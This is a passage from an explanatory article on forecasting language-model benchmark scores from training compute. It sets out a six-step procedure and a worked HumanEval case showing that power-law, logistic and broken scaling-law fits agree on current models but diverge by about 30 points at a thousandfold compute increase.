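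The researchers later tested another 2,400 open models, some released as late as March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit on most benchmarks, again with exceptions in mathematics. For frontier models, including closed ones, attainable scores clearly rose with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Level 5 or a mock AIME contest.

The slope of one of these curves is useful for budgeting, but it is a risky estimate of the causal effect of compute. Differences in developers' methods and distillation can bias it, as they can other estimates from released models.

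### A procedure for a thousandfold estimate

A forecaster can combine the strengths of these designs by working through six steps.

1. **Name what is held fixed.** This includes the recipe, the mix of data, the number of tokens per parameter, post-training, and how many attempts or how much thinking time each model gets. In the Pythia experiments, going from one attempt to 10,000 tripled the fitted exponent on compute.
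2. **Match the models.** Models from one ladder are best, followed by one family released over a short period with the same post-training. Models that learned from a larger teacher should be left out, as should scores close to guessing or to the maximum.
3. **Put compute in orders of magnitude.** Where compute is an estimate, repeat the analysis with the low and high values.
4. **Fit several curve shapes.** At least one should be able to level off below a perfect score. The prediction-error formula given earlier covers scatter around a straight line but not the choice of the wrong curve.
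5. **Hide the newest or largest models and predict them.** Hiding the largest tests extrapolation in compute. Hiding the newest tests whether changes in methods have made the curve out of date, which is also what regressions with date effects try to correct for. A forecast of a real product needs to pass both tests.
6. **Report a range.** It should cover every curve that did reasonably well in the fifth step, and widen with the distance between the test and the forecast.

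If the data or the recipe will also change, the forecaster should estimate the gain from that change separately, ideally from experiments that test each combination of old and new data and recipes.

### A worked case

The Apple models are good for trying this out because Krajewski and colleagues published their compute, losses and scores. The largest has 17.6 billion parameters and trained on 357 billion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand times that is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice GPT-4's compute. The measure is the models' accuracy on HumanEval without post-training, with one attempt per problem.

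We hold the recipe, the mix of data and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter fixed, which is already a strong assumption. The larger model would have about 560 billion parameters and need 11 trillion tokens. If a tenth of those still came from the same collection of mathematics problems, that collection would have to supply over a trillion tokens, far more than it is likely to contain.

The team fitted two curves to the scores. One is the power law for −log Q, which for HumanEval is

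−log Q = 7,785 × C^(−0.1752)

(The coefficients in the published table don't match the formula as labelled. They reproduce the reported scores if column *A* is read as e raised to the exponent on compute, and column *alpha* as the logarithm of the multiplier.) The other is a "broken" scaling law, a formula with six adjustable numbers that allows the trend to bend.

The power law can be compared with two simpler curves, a straight line in percentage points and a logistic curve. Both are drawn to match it at 3.8 × 10²¹ and 3.8 × 10²² FLOP.

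| Curve | Score at 3.8 × 10²² FLOP | Score at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 42% | 86% | 44 |
| Logistic | 42% | 84% | 42 |
| Power law for −log Q | 42% | 77% | 35 |
| Broken scaling law | 40% | 56% | 16 |

The curves agree to within 2 points on the largest model and differ by 30 points after a thousandfold increase.

Holding out the largest models doesn't show which curve is right. When the team fitted the curves to the smaller models, the power law missed the larger ones' HumanEval scores by an average of 1.7 points and the broken law by 2.9. Both errors are small, and so is the difference between them. The test also extrapolated only 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with three for the forecast.

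There are other reasons to doubt the lowest forecast. The broken law's bend is at 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 14 times the compute of the largest model, so the data can't locate it well. The broken law also implies that HumanEval scores can never exceed 57%, but OpenAI reported 67% for GPT-4. That score is between the two laws' predictions at GPT-4's estimated compute, which are 75% for the power law and 56% for the broken law. This is a weak check because GPT-4 had a different recipe and some post-training.

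The choice of curve matters just as much on other benchmarks. For TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the power law predicts that a thousandfold increase would raise the score from 49% to 84%, while the broken law predicts a rise from 45% to 51%. For GSM8K, the broken law fitted the smaller models well enough but predicts a score of 147%, because its formula doesn't cap scores at 100%.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that the HumanEval score will rise from about 42% to between 55% and 85%. The best single guess is 77%, the power law's prediction, because the power law did better on the hidden models. This range reflects only the choice of curve, and errors in the fitted numbers would widen it. It also applies to only one recipe on one fairly easy test.

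Training one more model would narrow the range considerably. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about 27 times the compute of the largest Apple model, the power law predicts 61% and the broken law 53%. That gap is several times the typical error in the earlier test, so one run of that size with the same recipe would probably show which curve is closer. It would use about a fortieth of the compute of the full thousandfold run.
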